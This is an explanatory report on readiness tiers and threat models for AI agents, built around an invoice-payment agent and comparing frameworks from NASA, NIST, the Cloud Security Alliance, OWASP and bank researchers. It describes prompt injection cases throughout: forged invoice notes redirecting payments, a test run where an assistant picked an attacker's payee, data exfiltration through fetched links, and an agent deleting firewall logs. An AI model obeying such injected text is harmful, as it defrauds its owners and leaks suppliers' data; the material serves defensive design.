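# Production readiness tiers for AI agents: graded engineering baselines and the threat models behind them

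## What readiness tiers and threat models are

A production readiness tier is a set of engineering requirements that an AI system must meet before its owner lets it do a given kind of work in production, meaning live operation with real users, data and money. Tiers are ordered, so a company might require much more of a system that pays its bills than of one that only sorts its mail. The idea has roots in software operations and spaceflight, and recent proposals adapt it to AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. A threat model is a statement of what the owner wants to protect, from whom, and which parts of the system must work to protect it. People who design tiers disagree about whether a tier is meaningful without a threat model.

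### From chatbot to agent

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for judging whether a company's agents are ready to deploy, distinguishes chatbots, which produce text, from agents, which can act. A person can ignore or correct a bad paragraph, but a bad action may have changed a record, disclosed data or created a debt before anyone looks at it.

A company that receives its suppliers' invoices by email could use a chatbot or an agent to help process them. With a chatbot, a clerk pastes in an invoice, asks whether the total matches the purchase order, and does everything else by hand. An agent reads the mailbox itself, extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, looks up the purchase order, compares it with the invoice, and prepares a payment in the banking system for someone to release. For this kind of work, *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise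 AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them against purchase orders and contracts, and executing the payments.

People use the word "agent" loosely. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes the use of "agentic AI" for everything from basic chat assistants to complex autonomous workflows. In this report, an agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a mail search or a payment form. A deployment is one agent in use, together with its model version, instructions, tools, permissions, data, users and human supervision. A deployment's authority is what its permissions let it read, change, send or spend.

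Readiness is a property of the deployment, so it can differ between two companies that run the same model on the same invoices. A company that lets the agent draft payments may be ready, while one that lets it send them may not be. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, distinguishes capability, which is what an agent can do under test, from readiness, which is whether an organization can deploy it safely, lawfully and accountably within a defined scope. This operating scope is the set of tasks, data, tools, users and limits for which the owner has approved the deployment. Sure makes defining the scope, including prohibited tasks, the first step of any evaluation, and warns that a vague boundary "creates evaluation failure."

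### Prompt injection

The invoice agent has to read what strangers send it, which exposes it to prompt injection, where text an agent reads causes it to follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose the notes field of an invoice says that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to a new account. A careful clerk would phone the supplier to check, but the agent may simply use the new account. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents while they run, describes this fraud, with the instruction hidden inside a legitimate-looking invoice, and adds that employees cannot reliably check invoice details at scale.

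*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a language model might follow instructions in a supplier's invoice. The developer's instructions and the invoice reach the model in a single prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed it with queries that keep commands and data apart, but David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can trick it into misusing. He advises developers to limit what the system can do if an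 attack succeeds, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

The attacker only needs to place content somewhere the agent will read it, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains. An accounts mailbox, for example, accepts mail from anybody. Chatbots that search the web can be tricked the same way, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) considers agents much more exposed because they retrieve from many sources, chain tool calls and act on the results with less oversight.

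*GreyZone* (2026) includes a test close to the running example. A banking assistant is asked to pay a bill, but the registered invoice contains a note meant to redirect the money from the real vendor to someone named Alice. In one run, the assistant looked up the invoice, put Alice down as the recipient and chose how to pay her, but the exchange stopped before it submitted a payment. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends on the definitions given below.

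### Is the service fit to operate?

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its large services running, take responsibility for a service only after it passes a production readiness review. *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes the procedure. One to three engineers meet the developers and agree on a reliability target. They study the design and recent incidents against a checklist written for that service, negotiate a ranked list of improvements, help make them, train the rest of the team, and gradually take over. Sample checklist questions include whether an update affects too much of the system at once and whether every user-visible failure triggers a suitable alert. The work typically took two or three engineers two or three quarters per service, so Google in effect tiered services roughly by importance, reserving the process for those that needed high reliability and giving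 the others documentation or a consultation.

The review covers six areas: architecture and dependencies, monitoring, emergency response, capacity planning, change management, and performance. Applied to the invoice agent, it would catch a mail connection that fails silently, or a new version that goes out to every subsidiary on the same morning. But none of the six areas is about attackers, and none is about how much the service may decide on someone else's behalf. For a conventional service the second omission does little harm, since developers fix in advance what the code will do with each kind of request. An agent picks its actions as it goes, partly on the strength of what it has just read. (Google has since completely rewritten *Site Reliability Engineering*, the book the chapter belongs to, and the new edition covers the impact of AI, so the chapter may not match the company's current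 practice.)

### Where has it been shown to work?

NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs) instead grade how realistic the setting was in which a technology last worked. NASA introduced them in the 1980s with seven levels and later expanded the scale to nine, according to the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*. In NASA's chart, *Technology Readiness Levels*, level 1 means that someone has observed and reported the basic principles. At level 4 a component works in the laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in a "relevant environment", at level 7 a prototype works in space, and at level 9 the system has flown successful missions. *Technology Readiness Levels* from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that other agencies and organizations also use the scale, some with tailored definitions.

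NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its systems engineering handbook, describes assigning a level as "determining what was demonstrated and under what conditions." Two of its rules also suit agents. A system takes the level of its lowest-rated part, so one element at TRL 2 puts the whole system at TRL 2. A proven system that moves to a new architecture and environment drops to TRL 5, at least until engineers show that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones. By analogy, an invoice agent that gets a new model and starts reading a different company's mail should not keep its old grade.

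The difficulty is the phrase "relevant environment," which NASA concedes can mean different things for different applications. Conditions in space don't adapt to the spacecraft, but the invoice agent's environment includes people who may study the agent and change their behavior in response. A year of honest invoices could earn the agent something like level 9 while providing almost no evidence about how it would handle the first forged one. The scale also doesn't measure authority, so a version that only reads invoices and a version that pays them could both reach the top level.

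Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, make a related complaint about the use of TRLs for military AI. A model can reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, and the levels don't account for data quality, transparency or whether operators trust the system sensibly. They keep the staged scale and add five criteria, each with a minimum standard: alignment with commanders' intent, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Their subject is narrow systems such as target recognition, so their criteria apply only partly to an invoice agent.

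Other adaptations stay closer to the original. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines levels 0 to 9, each ending with a review. The review panel changes as the work matures, from the research lead alone to applied and product engineers. Security and privacy come up at the level 4 review, and monitoring continues after deployment. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) applies nine levels to prompts, the written instructions given to a model, and includes a level for security and alignment. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) uses five levels for factory systems, from simulation only to formal certification.

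Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merge three earlier frameworks into one nine-level scale with an explicit formula:

level = min(e, c₁, …, c₆, r)

Here e is the level that the most realistic demonstration supports. Each c is a cap of 9, 6 or 4, where 9 means no known problem. The six caps cover task specification, data access, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge and algorithm maturity. The last term, r, is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field and 9 otherwise. An invoice agent with a successful pilot on live mail would have e = 7, but its score would drop to 4 if the company had not settled whether it may lawfully process the suppliers' data. None of the six caps covers attacks or excessive permissions, so an agent that accepts any forged invoice could still score 9.

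The same work gives a reason to be cautious about all such numbers. Vasquez and colleagues had a language model grade ten graduate theses, which averaged 4.7 on the original NASA scale and 6.2 on a version that European Commission researchers had adapted for AI. One thesis got a 7 on the adapted scale because its algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. Both scales run from 1 to 9, so a gap of 1.5 levels suggests that scores depend heavily on how the levels are worded, although the sample was tiny and there were no expert grades to compare against.

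### Baseline, tier, gate, assurance

A baseline is the minimum set of engineering requirements for a stated kind of deployment. The European standards body ETSI has published one for AI models and systems, and David C aligns his advice on prompt injection with it. For the invoice agent, a baseline might require that a person release every payment above a set amount, that emails be unable to change a supplier's stored bank details, and that the system log every tool call. A full baseline would require much more. A readiness tier is one of several ordered baselines, each of which permits a stated use.

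Some requirements should be gates, meaning that failing one blocks a tier whatever the other results are. Bousetouane argues for these "hard blocks" because an average can hide a fatal defect: an agent that scores well on accuracy, documentation and monitoring but misuses its payment tool should fail, yet it might pass under a weighted score.

Assurance means grounds for confidence that a requirement is met. Sure gives the example of a finance agent that prepares a $75,000 payment. The control is the rule that the payment instruction must not go out until the right people have approved it. Assurance is evidence that the rule holds, such as a record of who had approved what before the payment went out, and a replay of the same request with the approval missing. A log of past payments is weaker evidence, because it can show that nothing went wrong without showing that the control would have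 stopped a bad payment. Assurance also becomes outdated, so a tier result needs a lapse condition, which is a change or date after which the result no longer counts. Similarly, NASA's proven systems lose their readiness level in a new setting.

### A threat model in five items

A requirement such as "no email can alter bank details" rests on assumptions about who might try. A threat model puts those assumptions in writing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organizations, divides its threat model into the policy to enforce, what the adversary can do, which components to trust, and where the guarantees stop. Listing the protected assets separately brings the total to five parts.

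| Item | What it states | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What the owner wants to protect | The company's money and its records of suppliers' bank accounts |
| Adversary class | What a set of attackers controls, knows and can spend | Anyone who can email an invoice, repeatedly, without access to company systems |
| Properties to preserve | What must stay true under attack | Money goes only to accounts on the approved supplier record, which no email can change |
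| Trusted components | What must work correctly for the claim to hold | The supplier record, the payment system's checks and the person who releases payments |
| Exclusions | What the claim leaves out | Dishonest employees, a compromised bank, a real supplier who overcharges |

The language model is deliberately left out of the trusted components. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as untrusted, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and puts enforcement in software outside the model that checks each action before it happens. A more robust model helps, but the security claim does not depend on it. Trusting the person who releases payments is less safe. The same paper lists human operators as a weak link, and a clerk who approves four hundred payments a day may be approving them without reading them. If so, the table's assumption about that person is false, and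 the security claim based on it fails.

The properties row determines whether the Alice run counts as a successful attack. *GreyZone* counted an attack as successful only if it induced a payment, so the run in which the assistant chose Alice but never submitted the payment was a failed attack. If the stated property had been that invoice text must never determine the payee, the same run would have been a violation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the more lenient rule that a prohibited action blocked before execution is not a violation. That seems right when a control refused the payment, but it is less reassuring when the interaction merely ended early.

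### What should a higher tier mean?

Baselines can be ordered by three main criteria. On one view, a higher tier grants more authority. The invoice agent reads at the first tier, drafts payments at the second and sends them at the third, with stricter requirements at each step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from four other countries, gives the main reason for this approach: an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk." In one of its scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's broad access and approves payments without setting off an alert.

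In another view, an agent's tier depends on how capable an attacker it can withstand, while its permissions stay the same. Attackers range from a crude forger to a patient criminal group that knows how the agent works and adjusts each attempt based on the last. The third view bases the tier on evidence, following NASA's levels and the ML Test Score, a scored checklist for machine-learning systems. The agent moves up as its record grows from a simulation to a pilot to a year of audited operation.

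The same deployment can rank differently in these orders. Suppose an agent has sent payments for two years without a known error, and nobody has ever tried to deceive it. It ranks near the top on authority and, by NASA's measure, on evidence, but its rank against attackers is unknown. If its vendor advertises it as "tier 3", the buyer needs to ask which order the number comes from.

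## Tiers set by what the agent is allowed to do

US federal agencies have graded their computer systems by consequence since 2004. Under the standard FIPS 199, an agency judges how much harm would follow if a system lost confidentiality (the wrong people read its data), integrity (someone alters the data) or availability (it stops working). Each of the three is rated low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. The system's overall rating is the highest of the three, and a companion document, SP 800-53B, lists baseline controls for each level.

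An agency that ran the invoice agent might rate integrity high because the agent makes payments, confidentiality moderate because it handles suppliers' bank details, and availability low because clerks could process invoices by hand for a few days. The agent would then need the high baseline. If it couldn't make payments, its integrity rating might fall to low, but the bank details would keep the system's overall rating at moderate.

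The rating reflects how bad the outcome would be, whatever the cause, so nobody has to name an attacker to assign it. NIST, the US standards institute, draws the controls from a single catalog, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which covers hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters, structural failures and foreign intelligence services.

NIST has not yet extended the scheme to agents. It writes overlays to adapt its general controls to particular uses. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page last updated on October 20, 2026, still lists overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems as "proposed use cases", fourteen months after the concept paper. (An executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) The only outline so far,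 from January 2026, covers predictive AI. Until the agent overlays arrive, each agency has to adapt the general baselines to its agents itself.

### Why start from permissions?

The case for grading agents this way rests on what a company can know. It can list the permissions it granted, because somebody configured them. It can't list the people who will attack, or say how good next year's attacks will be. And permissions limit the damage whoever the attacker turns out to be. Suppose the invoice agent can pay at most $5,000 at a time and make at most 20 payments a day, and that three days might pass before someone reconciles the accounts. Then

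maximum loss = $5,000 × 20 × 3 = $300,000

and the figure is the same for a bored teenager, a criminal group and an agent that goes wrong on its own. The company can insure against that loss, or decide that it can't bear it and lower the limits. No test of the model's resistance to prompt injection yields so firm a number, because the next attacker may try something the testers didn't.

Permissions are also easy to inspect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft whose lead author once headed the US national bank regulator. It points out that banks already run systems for identity, entitlements and change control. An examiner can compare what those systems allow with what the bank says its agent may do.

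The argument holds only if software outside the model enforces the limits and the limits cover totals as well as single actions. A rule that sends every payment above $50,000 to an approver would still allow a hundred payments of $49,000, or $4.9 million in total, without approval.

The company also has to know what it has allowed its agents to do, which is hard. Hsu and colleagues report that many financial institutions struggle to say, in consistent terms, which agents they have in production and what those agents may do. One bank, BNY, says 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. Permissions can also combine across agents. If one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it, together they can move money even though none has permission to do all three. A company therefore knows the permissions it has granted better than it knows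 its attackers, but that knowledge takes work to acquire and goes out of date.

### From reading to paying

Several recent schemes use this reasoning to define readiness levels. Sure defines five. A Level 0 agent stays in a sandbox, with no access to production systems or sensitive data. A Level 1 agent retrieves and summarizes approved information, and people do the rest. A Level 2 agent prepares actions that a person must approve, and a Level 3 agent carries out limited actions itself. A Level 4 agent carries out whole approved workflows, with policy enforcement while it runs, a receipt for each controlled decision, and periodic review. Sure advises most companies to begin at Levels 1 and 2.

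*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, names its levels after jobs. An Intern observes and reports, for example by sorting security alerts. A Junior recommends actions and carries them out only after a person approves, for example when preparing purchase orders. A Senior acts within set limits, for example by issuing customer refunds, and tells people afterward. A Principal runs its own domain, such as security incident response, and brings only unusual cases to a person.

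Hsu and colleagues define their tiers by what the agent does and by who takes over when it can't continue. At T0 the agent only reads or suggests. At T1 it helps with one step each time a person asks, such as drafting a single client email. At T2 it works through a multi-step task, and a person approves every material action after seeing exactly which record or account it will affect. A T3 agent handles the whole task but calls for help when it is uncertain or a preset hazard trigger fires. A T4 agent acts without approval inside limits that software enforces, as card-fraud systems do when they decline a purchase within milliseconds. Its fallback is a safe state that the bank has defined and tested. Status U, for "unprofiled", applies when nobody has specified the limits or the fallback. The bank must then fix the gap, suspend the agent or document that it accepts a high risk.

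| What the invoice agent does | Sure | Cloud Security Alliance | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in a sandbox on sample invoices | Level 0 | no level | no tier |
| Reads real invoices and reports mismatches | Level 1 | Intern | T0 |
| Prepares payments, each of which a person approves | Level 2 | Junior | T2 |
| Pays within limits and tells someone afterward | Level 3 or 4 | Senior | T4 |
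| Pays within limits and asks for help with unusual cases | Level 3 or 4 | Principal | T3 |

The schemes agree until the agent starts to act by itself. After that, the Cloud Security Alliance places an agent that asks for help at the top and one that pays first and reports later a step below, while Hsu and colleagues reverse the order. The tiers correspond only roughly, but the schemes do disagree about how much a human fallback is worth. Hsu and colleagues see the handoff as the danger of T3, since the person called on may have become inattentive. They add that a T4 deployment with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 deployment with an unreliable person behind it. If that is right, a higher tier means more autonomy but not always more risk, and a company can't simply add requirements with each tier.

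Sure's step from Level 3 to Level 4, the top level, widens the agent's authority somewhat but mostly adds proof through receipts, replays and reviews. Sure also scores an agent's controls from 0 to 4. These scores are separate from the agent's level, despite the shared numbers, so a Level 2 agent may need Level 4 controls. A score of 0 means uncontrolled, 1 means people do the checking by hand, 2 means a document defines the control, 3 means software enforces it, and 4 means the company can also monitor it and replay its decisions. Each of twelve dimensions, such as tool safety and human oversight, gets its own score, and the high-risk dimensions need at least a 3 before production.

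The $75,000 payment shows why. The requester may create payments but may not approve any above $50,000. The agent's memory contains an earlier payment to the same vendor, which could look like a reason to go ahead. Sure scores tool safety at 1 without the framework's controls and 4 with them, because the controls ensure that the payment cannot go through until a finance approver signs, whatever is in the agent's memory. Sure makes clear that the case is invented, so the scores illustrate the scale and don't measure a benefit.

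### Promotion and demotion

Most tier schemes describe the levels but don't explain how an agent moves up. The Cloud Security Alliance requires an agent to pass five gates before each promotion: performance, security validation, business value, incident record and sign-off by named people. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior, so reaching Principal takes at least fourteen weeks. Accuracy must exceed 95% for promotion to Senior and 99% for promotion to Principal, with no critical incidents. A risk committee must approve every Principal.

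The order of the security tests is harder to defend. An agent needs a vulnerability assessment and a configuration audit to become a Junior, and also a penetration test to become a Senior. It doesn't need adversarial testing until it is due to become a Principal, but a Senior already acts alone. An invoice agent could therefore start paying suppliers before anyone had tested it with a forged invoice, unless the penetration testers happened to include one. The late timing is stranger because the framework lists prompt injection detection among its core requirements. For an agent that reads mail from strangers, adversarial testing would more naturally come before the first payment.

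Any significant incident demotes a Principal automatically. *Agentic Trust*, a commentary on the framework, gives fuller rules, under which one critical incident returns an agent of any rank to Intern, and three minor ones within the same evaluation period demote it by one level. If the company changes the underlying model, the whole evaluation resets. If a reset means starting over as an Intern, a company that changes models every three months would never have a Principal, because reaching that rank takes fourteen weeks and a quarter has thirteen. A reset makes sense because the old record describes a different system, though a company would probably want some way to carry part of that record over.

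The alliance later adopted the four levels as the operating model for its own governance architecture in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which leaves identifying threats to separate frameworks such as MAESTRO.

### Matching the controls to the deployment

A company can also grade the agent and its governance separately, then compare the two. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, proposes this in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. Infosecurity Magazine's report from the June launch, *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), lists six adoption tiers and four levels of governance maturity.

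| Adoption tier | Kind of agent |
|---|---|
| AT0 | "Shadow AI" that employees use without approval |
| AT1 | An assistant inside a vendor's product, fully under the vendor's control |
| AT2 | An AI platform with the company's data, unable to run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | An agent that an employee assembles from prompts and flows, without programming |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code |
| AT5 | An agent that the company built, with its own control of identity, tools and boundaries |

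Governance starts at Level 0, where the company doesn't recognize agents as a separate risk. Level 1 covers pilot projects without guardrails, and Level 2 adds written policies and human approval of high-impact decisions. At Level 3, the company monitors its agents continuously, enforces policy in software and can pause agents with a kill switch. Green cells mark a match between agent and governance, yellow cells a possible lack of full oversight, and red cells a deployment without the governance it needs. "Don't operate in the red cells," said Ariel Fogel, who co-led the report. A company with an agent in a red cell can either add controls designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions until existing controls suffice. Cutting permissions is usually faster, though teams under pressure to ship tend to forget that option.

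The adoption axis is a crude measure of authority, though, because it mostly records who built and controls the agent. The invoice agent would be AT1 if it came with the accounting software and AT5 if the company wrote it, but it could pay the same suppliers either way. An AT0 agent has the lowest number but may have the widest access, since nobody checked what it can reach. Infosecurity Magazine also describes the axis as extending to multi-agent and federated systems, although none of the six tiers has that name. The grid works better as a test of whether a company can see and stop the agents it has deployed.

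### What governments advise

The most cautious version of the authority view is in joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on May 1. The guidance has no numbered tiers, but it similarly recommends that organizations deploy agents in phases, widen their access and autonomy step by step, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to roll back. Under the guidance, the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. For high-stakes actions, the agencies want several agents to agree and a person to approve.

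In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent write access across its file systems so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Patching did not require permission to delete logs, so narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if the model's judgment were no better.

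The guidance also states that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and the Canadian edition from July, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), repeats the limit. Taken literally, this limit would rule out the invoice agent altogether, since suppliers' bank details are sensitive even if the agent only reads them. It is also hard to reconcile with the advice on high-stakes actions, which an agent under that limit would never take.

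Later Australian statements differ on whether low-risk use is a starting point or a limit. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organizations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". On August 11, after an agent behaved in ways its user hadn't intended, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and have a person review and approve what they do. A company could reasonably conclude from the two statements that wider authority is possible but must be earned, whereas private users should keep to low-risk tasks.

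The agencies consider threats as well as permissions. They tell operators to model threats before deployment and build test scenarios from those models. They also want each action classified by impact, reversibility and likelihood, which for a fraudulent payment depends on who is attempting it.

### A read-only agent can leak

All three ladders put reading near the bottom. The Cloud Security Alliance gives its Intern tier the lowest risk rating because the damage is "limited to information disclosure, incorrect analysis, or resource consumption." But disclosure can't be reversed, and for a hospital's records or a company's merger plans it may be the worst possible harm.

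A read-only agent often has a way to send a secret out. Suppose the invoice agent may open web links to fetch invoices that suppliers host online. A forged invoice contains an instruction to open an address on the attacker's server, with a list of other suppliers' bank account numbers added to the end. When the agent opens the address, the attacker's server logs the request with the account numbers in it, even though the agent has changed no record and sent no email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that compromised agents could use tools to carry data out stealthily, and that tools may operate outside the area a company monitors.

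FIPS 199 handles read-only systems better than the newer tier schemes do. It rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and the highest rating determines the baseline, so a system that only reads data can still need the high baseline. A scheme whose tiers run from reading to writing to making payments in effect rates only integrity.

Hsu and colleagues partly address this problem by attaching six modifiers to each autonomy tier. One modifier, data authority, records how sensitive the agent's data is, and they accept that it can materially raise the risk of a read-only deployment. But a footnote excludes data leakage and theft through cyber vulnerabilities from the whole scheme. A bank could therefore record that its T0 agent reads highly sensitive data, but the profile would not show whether a stranger could extract that data with an email.

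### The same permissions and different mail

Suppose two companies run identical invoice agents with identical payment limits. One agent reads a public mailbox, and the other reads only invoices that known suppliers upload to a portal after logging in. Both agents have the same maximum loss, $300,000 in the earlier example, and are on the same rung of every ladder in the table. But the first is exposed to anyone with an email account, while the second is exposed mainly to suppliers and to anyone who has stolen a supplier's password.

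Reading is also a permission, as a defender of authority tiers can fairly point out, and the first company could withdraw its agent's right to read a public mailbox. But the ladders grade reading by what it might reveal, and they would also have to grade it by what it lets in. The tier would then depend on who can write to each source the agent reads, which is already part of a threat model.

Grading actions one at a time can also miss the harm one action causes through a later one. Hsu and colleagues sort what agents do into twelve classes, from reading (A1) to creating other agents or giving them credentials (A12), mainly by how easily someone can reverse the result. They class moving funds as irreversible (A9) and updating an internal record as reversible (A5). Changing a supplier's stored bank details would probably count as A5, but it may be the most useful thing an invoice fraudster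 could get the agent to do. The change is reversible only until the company pays the supplier's next genuine invoice, because that payment passes every check and goes to the fraudster.

### When the person stops checking

Level 2, Junior and T2 rely heavily on a person to approve each action, but people check less as the machine gets better. Hsu and colleagues draw on a long line of automation research, from Lisanne Bainbridge's analysis of the supervisor's role to studies of drivers asked to take back the wheel. People who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged, and to approve actions by reflex.

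If the invoice agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, a clerk who approves 400 a day will see an error every two or three days. If the agent improves to one in 100,000, the clerk will see an error about once every 250 working days, or once a year. Few people could carefully read the 99,999 correct payments in between.

A more accurate agent can even make the whole arrangement worse. Suppose an early version gets 1% of payments wrong and an alert clerk catches 90% of the errors, so 0.1% of payments go out wrong. A later version gets only 0.2% wrong, but the clerk has learned to trust it and catches only 40% of the errors, so 0.12% go out wrong. These numbers are made up, and the effect in a real office could be smaller or larger. Forged invoices are the more serious problem. An agent that has improved on honest invoices may be no better at spotting forgeries, and if the clerk is the only real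 check, the share of forgeries that succeed has risen from 10% to 60%.

The Cloud Security Alliance names approval fatigue as a main risk of the Junior level, yet it makes promotion depend on an acceptance rate above 95%, which reviewers could reach by approving everything without looking. The framework's one case study has the same weakness. Within a month, an unnamed healthcare IT team approved more than 95% of its agent's recommendations without modification, which could mean that the recommendations were good or that the reviewers had stopped reading them. The promotion gates also list accuracy as a separate measure, which would help if somebody established it independently of the approvals.

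Hsu and colleagues accept a T2 claim only if the approval log shows people taking time over decisions, sometimes editing proposals and sometimes rejecting them. If the log shows people consistently approving proposals by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, regardless of its settings. Hsu and colleagues also suggest habituation tests, in which testers slip harmless but materially wrong proposals into the queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and block any approved ones before they take effect.

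Seeding errors seems to be the best available answer, but it measures only whether approvers notice the kinds of mistakes that testers thought of. A clerk may notice a wrong total and still approve a payment to a forged account, because the account number doesn't look wrong. To catch the forgery, the clerk needs to see the approved supplier record alongside the payment, and the agent must not be able to change that record. By comparison, Sure assesses whether the approval points are in the right places, a test that a company could pass even if its approvers weren't paying attention.

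A company that doubts its approvers can also stop depending on them for most payments, which fits the authority view well. It can lower the payment limits until it could bear the maximum loss with nobody checking, and have people review only the few payments above those limits, where they have time to phone the supplier.

### Adding axes

The general reply to these objections is that authority should be the first thing a company grades and shouldn't be the only one. Hsu and colleagues take this furthest. They replace the single tier with a statement about one deployment D:

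S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier. O is the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system may operate. Here it covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action that the agent may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. Each part can be tested. For example, the claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials permit something outside A⁺, even if the agent has never done it.

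Separating autonomy from action corrects a fault in the ladders. Hsu and colleagues note that, on the action axis alone, an autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. A ladder based on how often a person intervenes would rank the autonomous agent as riskier.

The strength of the evidence gets its own scale, so that a high tier can't pass for a well-tested one. At Level 1 the bank asserts the claim from its documents and settings, at Level 2 it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. Each axis has its own level, and the headline is the lowest:

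L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

A bank that hired an assessor to verify its agent's permissions, but only asserted that its approvers pay attention, would get a headline rating of Level 1. Certain safety requirements are gates. The profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it.

For banks with thousands of agents, Hsu and colleagues propose a profile for the platform on which employees build them. The profile limits the autonomy and actions of every agent on the platform, and software must enforce those limits. A single breach voids the profiles of all the agents that depend on the platform's profile. The authority view is most convincing here, because the platform's owner can guarantee a limit without knowing what 20,000 colleagues will build.

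The extra axes make agents harder to compare. A board can understand that an agent is "tier 3", but it can't rank two five-part profiles unless one is at least as demanding as the other in every part. Hsu and colleagues have already found 52 use cases for the domain axis and 55 controls, and they call the list of use cases preliminary. For a company with a handful of agents, a ladder with a few gates may be more useful than a full profile that nobody keeps up to date.

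Even the full profile doesn't record how strong an attacker the agent was tested against. Hsu and colleagues want test scenarios to include hostile inputs and instructions hidden in outside material, but they exclude the adequacy of cybersecurity from the profile. Two banks could file the same statement for their invoice agents even if one had tried a few crude forgeries and the other had hired a team that attacked for a month and changed its approach after every failure.

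## Tiers set by the attacker the system must withstand

A tier defined by the attacker an agent must withstand can distinguish those two banks' invoice agents. Such a tier specifies a class of attackers and what they must be unable to do, and an agent does not meet it if any attacker in that class does one of those things.

Suppose a vendor promises that an attacker whose only access is the accounts mailbox cannot make the agent pay an account outside the approved supplier record, even with 10,000 emails over 30 days. The buyer can hire testers to send the emails, and one payment to the wrong account refutes the claim. The promise also makes it clear from the start that the buyer is responsible for protecting passwords. If a thief steals a clerk's password and edits the supplier record, the vendor's claim is still true.

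Authority tiers can also be tested, but the test checks only whether an agent stays within its limits, so an agent limited to payments of $5,000 would pass even if it paid $5,000 to a fraudster.

### The 1985 risk index

The US Defense Department was matching protection to the least trusted user four decades ago. Its "Orange Book" sorted computer systems into security classes, from D for minimal protection through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) then told managers which class they needed. A manager rated the clearance of the least-cleared user from 0 (no clearance) to 7, rated the most sensitive data on a matching scale, and subtracted:

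risk index = R_max − R_min

R_max is the data rating and R_min is the user rating. If the user's rating was at least as high as the data's, the index was 1 if the system held special categories of data that some users were not authorized to see, and 0 otherwise.

| Risk index | Class required in an open environment | Class required in a closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C2 for sensitive data shared among fully cleared users | the same |
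| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 | beyond current technology | A1 or beyond current technology (the center's two volumes disagree) |
| 6 or 7 | beyond current technology | beyond current technology |

Top Secret data rated 5 and a user with Secret clearance rated 3, so that pairing had an index of 2 and needed a B2 system. An environment was open if the people who wrote the applications might have planted malicious code, and closed if their clearances and the controls on software changes made that unlikely. The guidance therefore stated which people were trusted, and it marked the pairings for which no available computer could protect the data by technical means alone.

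The most useful part for agents is the definition of a user, which includes people who never log in but supply input or receive output that nobody reliably reviews. In an example from the companion volume, *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985), a system holds Secret data and its least-cleared users have Confidential clearance, so the index is 1 and class B1 is enough. If the system's supposedly unclassified reports go to uncleared people without review, those people become indirect users, the index rises to 3, and B1 is no longer adequate.

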